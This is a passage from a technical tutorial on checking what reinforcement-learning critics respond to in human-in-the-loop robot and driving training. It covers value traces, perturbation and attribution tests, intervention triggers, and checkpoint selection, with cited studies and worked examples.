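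Sometimes an agent learns to avoid takeovers because of how the code handles them. When a program marks a takeover as the end of an episode, the *done* factor removes all later value from the target. If the rest of the episode is worth 5, the agent loses 5 at a takeover, in addition to any penalty the developer chose. Pronovost and colleagues tested this on the lunar lander with the takeover penalty set to zero. The agent should have kept its starting policy, but it learned to avoid takeovers and its success rate collapsed. They therefore keep the next state's value in the target even when a takeover ends the recording. A developer can repeat the test with a short run at zero penalty. If the agent still learns to avoid takeovers and does worse at the task, the way the program ends episodes is a likely cause.

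## Find out what the value network responds to

Averages and correlations show whether values are too high and whether they follow the success rate, but not which features of a state produce them. To find those features, a developer can freeze one checkpoint and vary its input, using successive moments of an episode, slightly different actions in one state, or an edited version of the scene.

### Score an episode that goes wrong

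A *value trace* plots the critic's output at every step of one recorded episode. Episodes with a failure and a recovery are the most useful, because in a smooth success, the line rises even if the critic only tracks elapsed time.

1. Choose episodes that the critic has not trained on.
2. Before looking at the values, mark when the failure begins, when the correction begins and when its result becomes visible.
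3. Write down whether the training target implies a rise or a fall at each stage. Under Proxy Value Propagation, for example, the value can rise as the car approaches the verge.
4. Score every step with the frozen critic and compare.

*ROVE* (2026), a study from XPENG Robotics, used traces to compare critics for a humanoid robot that erases a whiteboard and puts bread into a toaster. The critics score states from the robot's camera images. The reward is −1 for each step and −500 for a failure, with no discounting, so a state 60 steps from success is worth about −60. The researchers trained one critic with videos of people doing the tasks (180 per task, half of them failures) and one without. On the same held-out episode, the critic trained without the videos overvalued the half-erased whiteboard, probably because the robot's own data contained few such states. The critic trained with them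 gave it a lower value and followed the robot's progress more closely.

A second comparison tested plain regression against ROVE's training objective. Plain regression fits the critic to the recorded returns, so it averages over successes and failures. ROVE's objective uses a TD target that spans 16 steps, and weights errors by 0.7 when the target is above the current value and 0.3 when it is below. Suppose half the recorded continuations from a state return −100 and the other half −600. Regression gives a value of −350, and the uneven weights give −250. On a held-out episode with a failure and a recovery, the regression critic's value estimates were noisy. With ROVE's objective, the estimates fell while the robot failed to erase the writing and rose when it wiped again.

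Each comparison uses a single episode, as does the trace in the PACT study, so this evidence shows that a critic can make such errors but not how often it does. The second comparison also changes both the target and the weights, so their effects can't be separated from the figure. Over three rounds of training, the robot's successes rose from 9 to 16 out of 20 whiteboard trials and from 17 to 26 out of 30 toaster trials, but those gains also reflect new data and a retrained policy.

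The uneven weights in ROVE's training target deliberately make the values optimistic, so −250 is not a forecast of the average result. After a takeover, the target applies the penalty of 500 when the operator has adjusted to the robot's pose and starts to make progress. If success is 60 steps away at that point, the return jumps from about −560 to −60. A sharp rise in the trace there may partly come from the placement of the penalty.

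### Use many episodes and replay some backwards

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested pretrained value models on 2,792 recorded episodes from 35 robot tasks. These models estimate progress from video and a written instruction. One test uses sets of three episodes that begin with the same failure but continue differently. The table shows the expected direction of the values.

| What happens after the failure | During the failure | During the next stage | Once the result is visible |
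|---|---|---|---|
| The robot carries on without correcting it | Fall | No rise | Not applicable |
| The robot corrects it | Fall | Rise | Rise |
| The robot tries to correct it and fails | Fall | Rise | Fall |

A model gets credit for an episode only if it gets the direction right at every stage. Random guessing would score about 17 per cent. The best model scored 34 per cent without a demonstration of the task and 39 per cent with one. For several models, the values rose during the attempted correction but often did not fall after it failed. The two VLAC models, from the family ROVE used to build its critic, scored 5 and 9 per cent without a demonstration. ROVE trained a new output network for its critic, so these scores don't apply to that critic, but a developer shouldn't assume that a pretrained critic recognises recovery.

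It is debatable whether the value should be expected to rise during a failed correction. A critic that predicts the failure early correctly keeps the value low, but it would score lower as a result.

Another test plays a successful episode forwards and then backwards as one continuous video. The values should rise in the first half and fall in the second. TOPReward-32B's values had a rank correlation with time of 0.94 on forward playback, but its average score over the two halves of the combined video was only 0.25, which implies roughly −0.4 for the backward half. Its values mostly kept rising while the robot appeared to undo its work. A critic that scores one state at a time gives the same values in either direction, so this test is useful only for critics that take several frames as input.

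Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *RynnValue* that such a critic can ignore the scene if the frames always come in order and at regular intervals, because it can infer the value from a frame's position in the sequence or from the values it predicts for other frames. They therefore sampled frames at irregular times, shuffled them during training and stopped each prediction from drawing on the others. Their two models scored 0.82 and 0.83 on the forwards-and-backwards test, so they did respond to reversals. On long tasks in which the robot returns to similar-looking positions, however, the correlation between their values and time was about −0.24, so they did not keep track of the work already done.

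### Change the action slightly

A trace shows how the value changes between states. A developer can add noise to the action to see how much the critic's value differs between actions in the same state. Luo, Xu and colleagues did this for a robot arm that inserts a memory module into a computer motherboard, in the paper that introduced HIL-SERL, *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

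1. Take a recorded state and action, with each part of the action scaled to lie between −1 and 1.
2. Add random noise, drawn evenly from −0.2 to 0.2, and score the changed action.
3. Repeat this 100 times and calculate the variance of the 100 values.
4. Plot the variance against the position of the gripper, and repeat for later checkpoints.

The researchers call states with a high variance *critical*, because a slightly different action there has a very different value. They also counted how often the robot visited each position. Over training, the visits formed a funnel that narrowed from the scattered starting positions to the slot. The most visited states in the funnel gained higher values and higher variance. With HG-DAgger, which has no critic, the visits stayed more spread out. The final HIL-SERL agent succeeded in all 100 test trials, and the HG-DAgger agent in 29 per cent.

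TD learning should produce this if the critic learns to distinguish precise from imprecise movements on the way to the slot. The funnel is direct evidence that the robot's behaviour became more consistent. The variance is weaker evidence, because it measures how much the critic's value estimates differ between movements, not whether they rank the movements correctly.

The arithmetic shows why. If the value changes in a straight line with one part of the action, with slope g, noise of ±c gives a variance of

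g² × c² / 3

With c = 0.2, slopes of +1 and −1 both give a variance of 0.013, so a critic that assigns higher values to moving away from the slot can have the same variance as one that assigns higher values to moving towards it. In Proxy Value Propagation, accidentally swapping the +1 and −1 labels would also train the critic to assign sharply different values to actions, but with the ranking reversed.

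The variance can also change for reasons unrelated to what the critic has learned about actions. Doubling every value quadruples the variance, so some growth is normal as values rise from near 0 early in training. The variance also depends on how far the action is from the best one. If the value falls with the square of that distance, the variance is about 35 times as large for an action 0.3 away as for the best action itself. So if the developer scores the actor's current actions, the variance can fall because the actor has improved, even if the critic hasn't changed.

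The direction that raises the value most is therefore worth saving along with the variance. In a simulator, the developer can then use the forced-action test described earlier to compare that direction with the opposite one. If moving in the higher-valued direction does not lead to more successes, the critic's strong response to direction is wrong or irrelevant.

### Edit the observation

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) changed details of the scene. Their PPO agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements. The agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond.

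The researchers took 3,483 states from just before the agent collected its first diamond. They made four versions of each, one for every combination of having or lacking the diamond and the pickaxe, and left everything else unchanged. The critic assigned the highest value to the version with both items in 95.6 per cent of cases, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random values. The corresponding figure for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, was 87.7 per cent. The critic also assigned a higher value to a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, than to an unripe one in 99.3 per cent of cases.

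The diamond result is good evidence that the critic responds to both objects, but the ordering alone doesn't prove that it has learned the rule connecting them. Both critics in this invented example pass the test.

| Version of the state | Critic that adds a fixed amount for each object | Critic that has learned the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither object | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Diamond only | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Pickaxe only | 0.7 | 0.4 |
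| Both objects | 1.0 | 1.3 |

A stricter test compares how much the diamond adds to the value estimate with and without the pickaxe. It adds 0.3 either way for the first critic, but for the second it adds 0.9 with the pickaxe and nothing without it. The simple explanation is less likely for the Crafter critic, because extra items in the agent's inventory usually lowered its value estimates.

Naderi and colleagues discovered the inventory's effect on value estimates by swapping the inventories of early and late states from the same episode. In 89.1 per cent of 10,000 pairs, the late inventory lowered the value of both states. The agent has no memory, so its inventory is a reasonable sign of how many rewards it has collected and how few remain. But relying on the inventory can hide what else the network has learned. The network usually gave visible stone a lower value when the agent held the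 wooden pickaxe needed to mine it than when it did not.

The values also helped expose a fault in the reward. Each lost point of health reduced the reward by 0.1, but walking into lava ended the episode without a penalty, and the agent did this in 69 per cent of test episodes. The critic's value was negative in 72 per cent of the states just before the agent entered the lava. When Naderi and colleagues trained an agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava and completed the two hardest achievements more often.

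A developer can score the same edited states at every checkpoint to see roughly when the critic learns a rule. In Crafter, the share of correct orderings rose as the agent began to succeed at the achievement. These results come from one main training run, and the edits were not perfectly neutral. For example, one edit replaced diamonds with stone, which the agent can also mine. The test also used states in which the agent was about to succeed, so it doesn't show how the critic values a distant diamond.

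MetaDrive's numerical states are easy to edit, but careless edits can easily create impossible ones. An edit that moves the car a metre to the left must also change its distance from both edges of the road. For Proxy Value Propagation, the developer should compare the values of different actions within the edited state. Close to the left edge, steering right should have a higher value than steering left, whatever the overall level of the values.

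### Trace the value back to objects

Editing tests only the features the developer thinks of. *Attribution* starts from the output and divides it among parts of the input or of a hidden layer. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied it to an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the end of the level. The agent gets a reward only for reaching the coin, so its value network estimates the discounted chance of completing the level.

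1. Choose a hidden layer and record its activations, A, for one image.
2. Scale the activations up from zero to A in ten steps. At each step, calculate the gradient, which measures how much the value would change with a small change in each activation.
3. Average the gradients and multiply each by its activation. The results add up to approximately the value for the image minus the value when all the activations are zero.
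4. Group the results from a few thousand images into a small number of features, and name each feature after the objects that activate it most.

Coins generally raised the value, and enemies and buzzsaws lowered it. The method also explained some errors. The value once jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. Another time it dropped from 94 to 85 per cent because the network misidentified the crouching character as a buzzsaw.

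To check the buzzsaw feature, the researchers edited the network's weights to remove it. The agent then failed 12.76 per cent of levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37 per cent, while other failures hardly changed. The original agent failed 32.2 per cent of levels because of buzzsaws when they were invisible, so the edited network still had other ways to detect them. The edit confirms that the feature detects buzzsaws and affects behaviour, but it doesn't test the value output separately, because the actor and critic shared these layers.

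The sign of an attribution can mislead when two objects always appear together. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 point for each object, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same total, but the second makes the wall look unfavorable.

Attribution also needs varied training data. When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on only 100 levels, most of the features made no sense, and the estimated value rose smoothly, as if the network had memorised the time left in each level. These agents completed almost all the training levels but only 62 to 64 per cent of new ones. A smoothly rising value trace on familiar episodes can therefore be a sign of memorisation.

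### Check whether the actor follows the critic

A correct description of what the critic responds to may not describe what the agent does. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

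The researchers then compared the critic's values for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. On the training levels, this critic would have looked correct, because its values rose as the agent approached the coin.

The actor's behavior didn't match the critic's values. In a version of the game where the agent could pass through the end wall, the critic's value peaked just before the wall. The actor ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, whereas an actor that pursued high values would have stopped there or turned back. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic gave the highest value to being at the wall, and the reward was for the coin. All three coincided during training, so the data didn't force the actor and critic to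 agree in other situations.

The actor and critic can learn different objectives because PPO uses the critic only during training, to estimate whether an action turned out better than expected. Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value function.

The two networks also need different information. Two states can have the same value even if one calls for a left turn and the other for a right turn. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured what PPO's hidden layers encode when the actor and critic have separate networks instead of a shared one. On a set of video games, compared with the shared layers, the critic's layers carried 41 per cent more information about value and 48 per cent less about which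 action the agent had taken, while the actor's layers carried 23 per cent more about the action.

When the actor and critic share layers, those layers can end up serving mainly the actor. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares agents trained on the same maze with PPO and with DQN, which chooses actions directly from its values. Both solved the maze, but PPO's shared layers grouped states by the best action, and its critic's value estimates across the maze were less accurate than DQN's. An agent can therefore have a good policy even when its value estimates are poor.

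In Proxy Value Propagation, the actor trains to maximise the critic's output, which should keep its actions closer to those the critic values most. But it trains only on states from the buffer, so its actions may diverge from the critic's values in new states. A developer can measure the difference by using the critic to score the actor's action and, say, 200 random actions in the same state. If many random actions score much higher, the actor is not following the critic there. The comparison should cover both familiar and new states. If the actor's action scores near the top, it matches the critic's values, but both networks may be wrong in the same way.

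To find out what the agent pursues, the developer has to separate the goal from whatever usually accompanies it, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. For example, if every training route followed the main flow of traffic, the test should include routes that leave it. Including such cases in training can also help. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents ran past it far less often.

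## Decide when to call the human, stop training or keep a checkpoint

A program may call a person when a value estimate indicates trouble, and a developer may stop a run or keep a checkpoint because its value estimates look good. An estimate can be good enough for deciding when to call a person and still be useless for choosing a checkpoint, because calling a person only requires telling trouble from normal progress within an episode, while choosing a checkpoint requires comparing different agents.

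### A value that is high when help is needed

Proxy Value Propagation needs a supervisor who watches every step. The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), which the same group introduced in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, lets the program decide when to ask. An expert supervises the first one or two drives, and the program trains a critic on them with the labels reversed:

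AIM loss = (Q(s, expert action) + 1)² + f × (Q(s, agent action) − 1)²

The agent action is the action the current policy would take in state s. The factor f is 1 if the squared distance between the two actions exceeds a tolerance ε, and 0 otherwise. The program sets ε to the average squared distance after the supervised drives. The program also adds the reward-free TD loss, so a value can rise before the mistake happens.

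During training, the program calls the expert when the value of the agent's action exceeds a threshold β, the 95th percentile of the agent's values over the states it drove through alone. The expert hands back control once the agent's action and the expert's are within ε of each other.

These values should fall as the agent improves. When the agent's action comes within ε of the expert's, f becomes 0 and the +1 label disappears. The network's output for the agent's action then drops, because that action is almost the same as the expert's, which has the label −1. In Proxy Value Propagation, by contrast, an overridden action keeps its label for the rest of training.

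The rate of requests is harder to interpret than the values, because β moves with the values. If every value drops by 0.5, so does β, and the same states still trigger a call. Requests become rarer only when the agent's current states have lower values than the older states in the buffer. That seems to have happened on a simple test road with traffic cones and a roadblock, where the agent stopped asking for help after 4,000 steps. A developer should therefore log β along with the requests.

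AIM uses its critic only to decide when to ask the expert for help. The actor learns by copying the expert's actions, so it doesn't drift towards actions that the critic overrates.

### AIM against Thrifty-DAgger

The main comparison is with *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), which calls the expert when a state is unfamiliar or risky. It defines risk as 1 minus a learned Q-value, which estimates the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal. This Q-value only has to be accurate enough to tell risky states from others, whereas an actor needs much finer distinctions to choose between similar actions.

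Both methods had a budget of 2,000 expert steps.

| Task and method | Success without help | Expert steps used | All training steps | Takeover rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, AIM | 82% | 1,900 | 7,700 | 24% |
| MetaDrive, Thrifty-DAgger | 58% | 2,000 | 9,500 | 21% |
| MiniGrid with four rooms, AIM | 63% | 400 | 4,400 | 9% |
| MiniGrid with four rooms, Thrifty-DAgger | 42% | 2,000 | 7,400 | 27% |

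The MetaDrive gap is large compared with the standard deviations over five training runs (6 and 3 percentage points). AIM had a slightly higher takeover rate there than Thrifty-DAgger but produced a much better agent. Without the TD loss, AIM's success rate fell to 57 per cent.

Proxy Value Propagation reached 62 per cent in MetaDrive, but the comparison with AIM depends on how the study counts effort. It counts every step the expert has to watch, so Proxy Value Propagation used up its budget after 2,000 total steps, while AIM had 7,700.

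The expert in all these experiments was a program. In MetaDrive, it was a driving policy trained for 20 million steps, which succeeded in 84 per cent of its own drives. It responds at once and never gets tired. If a person needs three seconds to look up and take the wheel, the car drives 30 steps in that time, so the value would have to rise at least 30 steps before the danger. The results are good evidence that AIM calls the expert at useful moments, but how well it works with people is still unknown.

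### Acting on the recent trend

A robot that lines up a part before inserting it may spend several steps in low-value states without needing help. *UniIntervene*, from June 2026, therefore acts on the recent trend in the value.

Its frozen value function learned from recorded successes and failures. In a successful episode, the progress label rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. In a failed one it stays at 0. With V for the current value, the risk is

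risk = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − rise in V at the step i steps ago), for i = 0 to 7

The sum measures how far progress over the last eight steps has fallen short of 0.005 per step, with more weight on recent steps. If the value stays at 0.3, the risk is 0.7 × 5.70 × 0.005, or about 0.02. If it is at 0.3 and rising by 0.01 per step, the risk is about −0.02. A second network learns to predict the risk, and the program converts the prediction into a score between 0 and 1. The program intervenes when the score reaches 0.5, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 0.

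Adding 0.3 to every value would leave the rises unchanged, so a constant error rarely matters. The expected rate of 0.005 does matter, because the labels rise more slowly than that in a flawless episode of more than about 200 steps. A trigger that followed the formula exactly would fire throughout such an episode. The two episodes shown in the study were shorter, at 42 and 95 steps. The trained trigger may depart from the formula, because it also learns from steps that a separate rule marks as declines, plateaus or sudden drops.

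When the trigger fires, a recovery policy steers the robot towards a high-value state from an earlier, similar episode, and the human handles what remains. On five tasks with a real robot arm, people controlled 14.6 per cent of the training steps, compared with 34.3 per cent under HIL-SERL alone. The final agents succeeded in 88 of 100 test episodes (20 per task), against 81 for HIL-SERL, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The drop in human control is much larger, but part of it comes from the recovery policy doing work that people did before, so the human takeover rate is an even weaker measure of the agent's quality than usual.

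*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general-purpose model that estimates progress from camera images, so nobody has to train a value function for the task. The program calls a person when estimated progress has fallen almost steadily over the last 75 steps, by at least 0.05, or has shown no upward trend over the last 225 steps. Under the second rule, a robot can repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before the program calls for help. Both rules react only once the failure shows in the images, so they suit failures such as a dropped block better than a car heading for a wall.

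Their test of the trigger is worth copying. They recorded complete episodes without interrupting the robot, then checked when the trigger would have fired. At its best settings, the trigger reached a *balanced accuracy* of at least 0.96 on each of four simulated tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed episodes in which the trigger fired and the share of successful episodes in which it did not. Settings usually transferred to other tasks when they were tuned on three tasks, but not reliably when they were tuned on only one.

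### Errors that nobody is called to see

If a program uses a value estimate to decide when to call the expert, the estimate also determines which errors the expert can correct. Suppose an AIM critic gives a high value to swerving and a low one to passing parked cars too closely. The program calls the expert when the agent swerves, and the agent learns to stop swerving. It never calls the expert for the close passes, so there is no expert action to compare with the agent's, and the critic gets no label that would raise the value of passing too closely. The takeover rate can fall to zero while the agent still passes too closely. TD learning can raise that value only if the close passes lead to states that already have high values.

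A developer can't tell from records of the calls how many necessary calls were never made. If 45 of 50 calls were necessary, the developer knows only that 5 were wasted.

Asking people to rate the agent's requests for help leaves the same gap. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan train a value function to decide when to hand over control. The person says whether each request was justified and whether the latest stretch of human control was better than the one before. The person doesn't have to watch while the agent drives, which makes the work easier, but so can't report a missing request. The driving agent learns from an RLIF-style penalty on the step before each request, so it isn't penalized for a danger that the value function misses. A model trained on the person's comparisons also scores steps under agent control,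 which may catch some missed dangers, but no person checks those scores.

The remedy is the random clip review described earlier for missed errors, because it doesn't depend on the values. If an error occurs in a share p of clips, the number of random clips needed for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

or roughly 3/p.

| Share of clips with the error | Clips needed if the reviewer notices every error | Clips needed if the reviewer notices 80% |
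|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |

The number of clips to review depends on how rare the error is, not on how long training lasted. At ten seconds each, 299 clips take about 50 minutes to watch. That is a twelfth of a ten-hour recording but most of a 40,000-step MetaDrive session, so the reviewer might as well watch all of the shorter one.

The reviewer should not see the values. If the reviewer finds an error, the developer needs corrective actions for it, because watching alone gives the critic no labels. A program can also call the expert live at random times, about once every few minutes. This takes more time than reviewing clips but adds human actions in the states where the critic is confident.

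### Keep the checkpoint that passes a separate test

An agent's performance can rise and fall during training, so the last checkpoint may not be the best. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of choosing which policy to keep. They trained agents with PPO in seven simulated environments, with 30 seeds each, and estimated the true return of every policy from 500 starting states.

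- The *last* rule keeps the final policy.
- The *training* rule keeps the policy with the highest average return over the 50 most recent training episodes.
- The *validation* rule runs five separate episodes from fixed starting states and keeps the policy with the highest average. These episodes could cost up to about 20 per cent as much as the training itself.

The training estimates were too smooth and often kept rising when the true return did not. They showed drops in the true return late, weakly or not at all. This is expected, because the 50 episodes included some from older policies, the agent acted with exploration noise, and the same data had already been used to update the policy. The validation estimates followed the true return closely, including its drops.

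The benefit of validation depended on how much the agent had deteriorated. Leaving out ties, validation chose a better policy than the last checkpoint in 66 per cent of comparisons when deterioration was low, and in every comparison when it was high. It chose a better policy than the training rule in 75 per cent of comparisons when deterioration was low and 92 per cent when it was high. But in most cases all three rules found a policy close to the best, so a developer whose agent improves steadily loses little by keeping the last checkpoint.

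The training estimates in this study were averages of real returns. A proxy value is a less direct measure of performance, so it is unlikely to be a safer basis for choosing a checkpoint.

Five episodes are not always enough. Echevarrieta and colleagues also measured how many starting states it took to rank a run's policies almost the same way as their 500-state reference did, and the number ranged from 5 for a hopping robot to 250 for a lunar lander. Choosing between several good checkpoints takes more starting states, because these rankings include the early, clumsy policies, which are easy to tell apart from later ones.

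### The best of many tests is too good

Testing many checkpoints and reporting the best result itself biases the estimate upward. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 70 per cent, and the developer tests each on 20 episodes. The best result will average about 85 per cent, and about three times in ten at least one checkpoint will score 90 per cent or more. With 100 episodes each, the best result would average about 77 per cent.

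To remove the bias, the developer runs fresh episodes with the chosen checkpoint and reports only their results. In the example, the new result would average 70 per cent. If the checkpoints differ in quality, choosing the best one usually brings a real gain, and the fresh test measures how much of the apparent gain remains.

Peng and colleagues tested every checkpoint and reported the best one, so the success rates of Proxy Value Propagation are probably somewhat too high. They don't give the number of test episodes, but the CARLA success rates from single runs are all close to multiples of 1/15, which suggests 15 episodes. If ten checkpoints each had a true success rate of 60 per cent, the best result in tests of that size would average about 79 per cent. The other methods in the study had the same advantage, so picking the best checkpoint can't explain a gap as large as 73 against 27 per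 cent. The overestimate matters more to someone who wants to know how often the agent will reach its destination. The AIM results also come from the best checkpoints.

### A log that looks healthy

Agents trained on corrections sometimes seem to get worse. In the Reward-DAgger study, Li and colleagues tested Thrifty-DAgger on stacking blocks with a real robot. Its success rate without help went from 65 to 70 and then to 55 per cent over two rounds of training. Each test had only 20 episodes, so the drop was from 14 successes to 11, and two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about four times in ten.

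The invented log below, from a driving agent trained with Proxy Value Propagation, has larger tests, each with 50 drives in new scenes. The value is the average for the actor's current actions on a fixed set of states, and the margin is the stored margin at takeovers.

| Checkpoint | Training steps | Value | Margin | Takeover rate | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 45% | 30% |
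| 2 | 10,000 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 32% | 52% |
| 3 | 15,000 | 0.37 | 1.6 | 22% | 74% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 0.46 | 1.7 | 15% | 70% |
| 5 | 25,000 | 0.53 | 1.8 | 10% | 56% |
| 6 | 30,000 | 0.58 | 1.8 | 7% | 44% |

The tests in the last column suggest that the agent was at its best around checkpoint 3 and has since lost much of what it had learned. The other columns look like those of a good run, because the value rises and begins to level off, the margin is wide, and the supervisor has less and less to do. A developer who saw only those columns would probably stop after checkpoint 6 and keep it.

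The developer can work through the checks in this order.

1. **Repeat the test.** Checkpoint 3 was chosen because it scored highest, so its 74 per cent is probably a little too high. On 100 fresh drives each, checkpoint 3 succeeds 71 times and checkpoint 6 succeeds 45 times. The 95 per cent intervals, 61 to 79 and 36 to 55 per cent, don't overlap. The decline is real.
2. **Check the range.** The highest value is 1.02, and the update handles the end of an episode correctly. Nothing points to runaway values.
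3. **Rule out a change in the states.** The value comes from a fixed set, so the rise reflects a change in the networks.
4. **Test on the training scenes.** Checkpoint 6 succeeds in only 48 per cent of drives there. If it had merely memorised the training scenes, it would do much better on them than on new ones.
5. **Sort the failures.** Most of the additional failures are collisions with parked cars.
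6. **Review the driving without takeovers.** The 5,000 steps before a checkpoint last just over eight minutes, so a second person can watch all of them. Before checkpoint 3, the supervisor let 4 errors through. Before checkpoint 6, it was 19, and in 15 of those the car passed a parked car too closely.

The takeover rate may have fallen because the supervisor had stopped correcting one kind of error, perhaps from tiredness or after seeing it so often do no harm. Those close passes therefore got no −1 label, and the margin stayed wide because it covers only the states in which the supervisor took over.

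The developer decides to stop the run and keep checkpoint 3. If 71 per cent isn't good enough, the developer can resume from that checkpoint with the replay buffer from the same moment, a rested supervisor and more routes past parked cars. Resuming with the later buffer would bring back the uncorrected close passes.

Training could have stopped earlier. The drop from 74 to 70 per cent at checkpoint 4 was little evidence that the agent had got worse, since two equally good agents would differ by at least four points in most pairs of 50-drive tests. The 56 per cent at checkpoint 5 was a good reason to pause and run the fresh test then. It helps to write down a rule before training starts, such as pausing whenever a result is 15 points below the best so far, because healthy-looking curves make it tempting to carry on.

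### What to disclose

A reader can judge a report of such training only if it includes the following details:

- what the critic's target was, including the labels or rewards, the discount factor and the treatment of episode endings
- which actions and states the value curves cover, and whether the states stayed fixed
- whether the supervisor was a person or a program, who or what decided when to take over, and how many steps the supervisor had to watch as well as control
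- how many random checks people made of driving without takeovers, and what they found
- how many training runs there were, including any that the developer abandoned
- how many checkpoints the developer tested, on how many episodes each, how they chose one, and its result on fresh episodes

For the log above, the last item is that the developer tested six checkpoints on 50 drives each, chose the third, and recorded 71 successes in 100 new drives.
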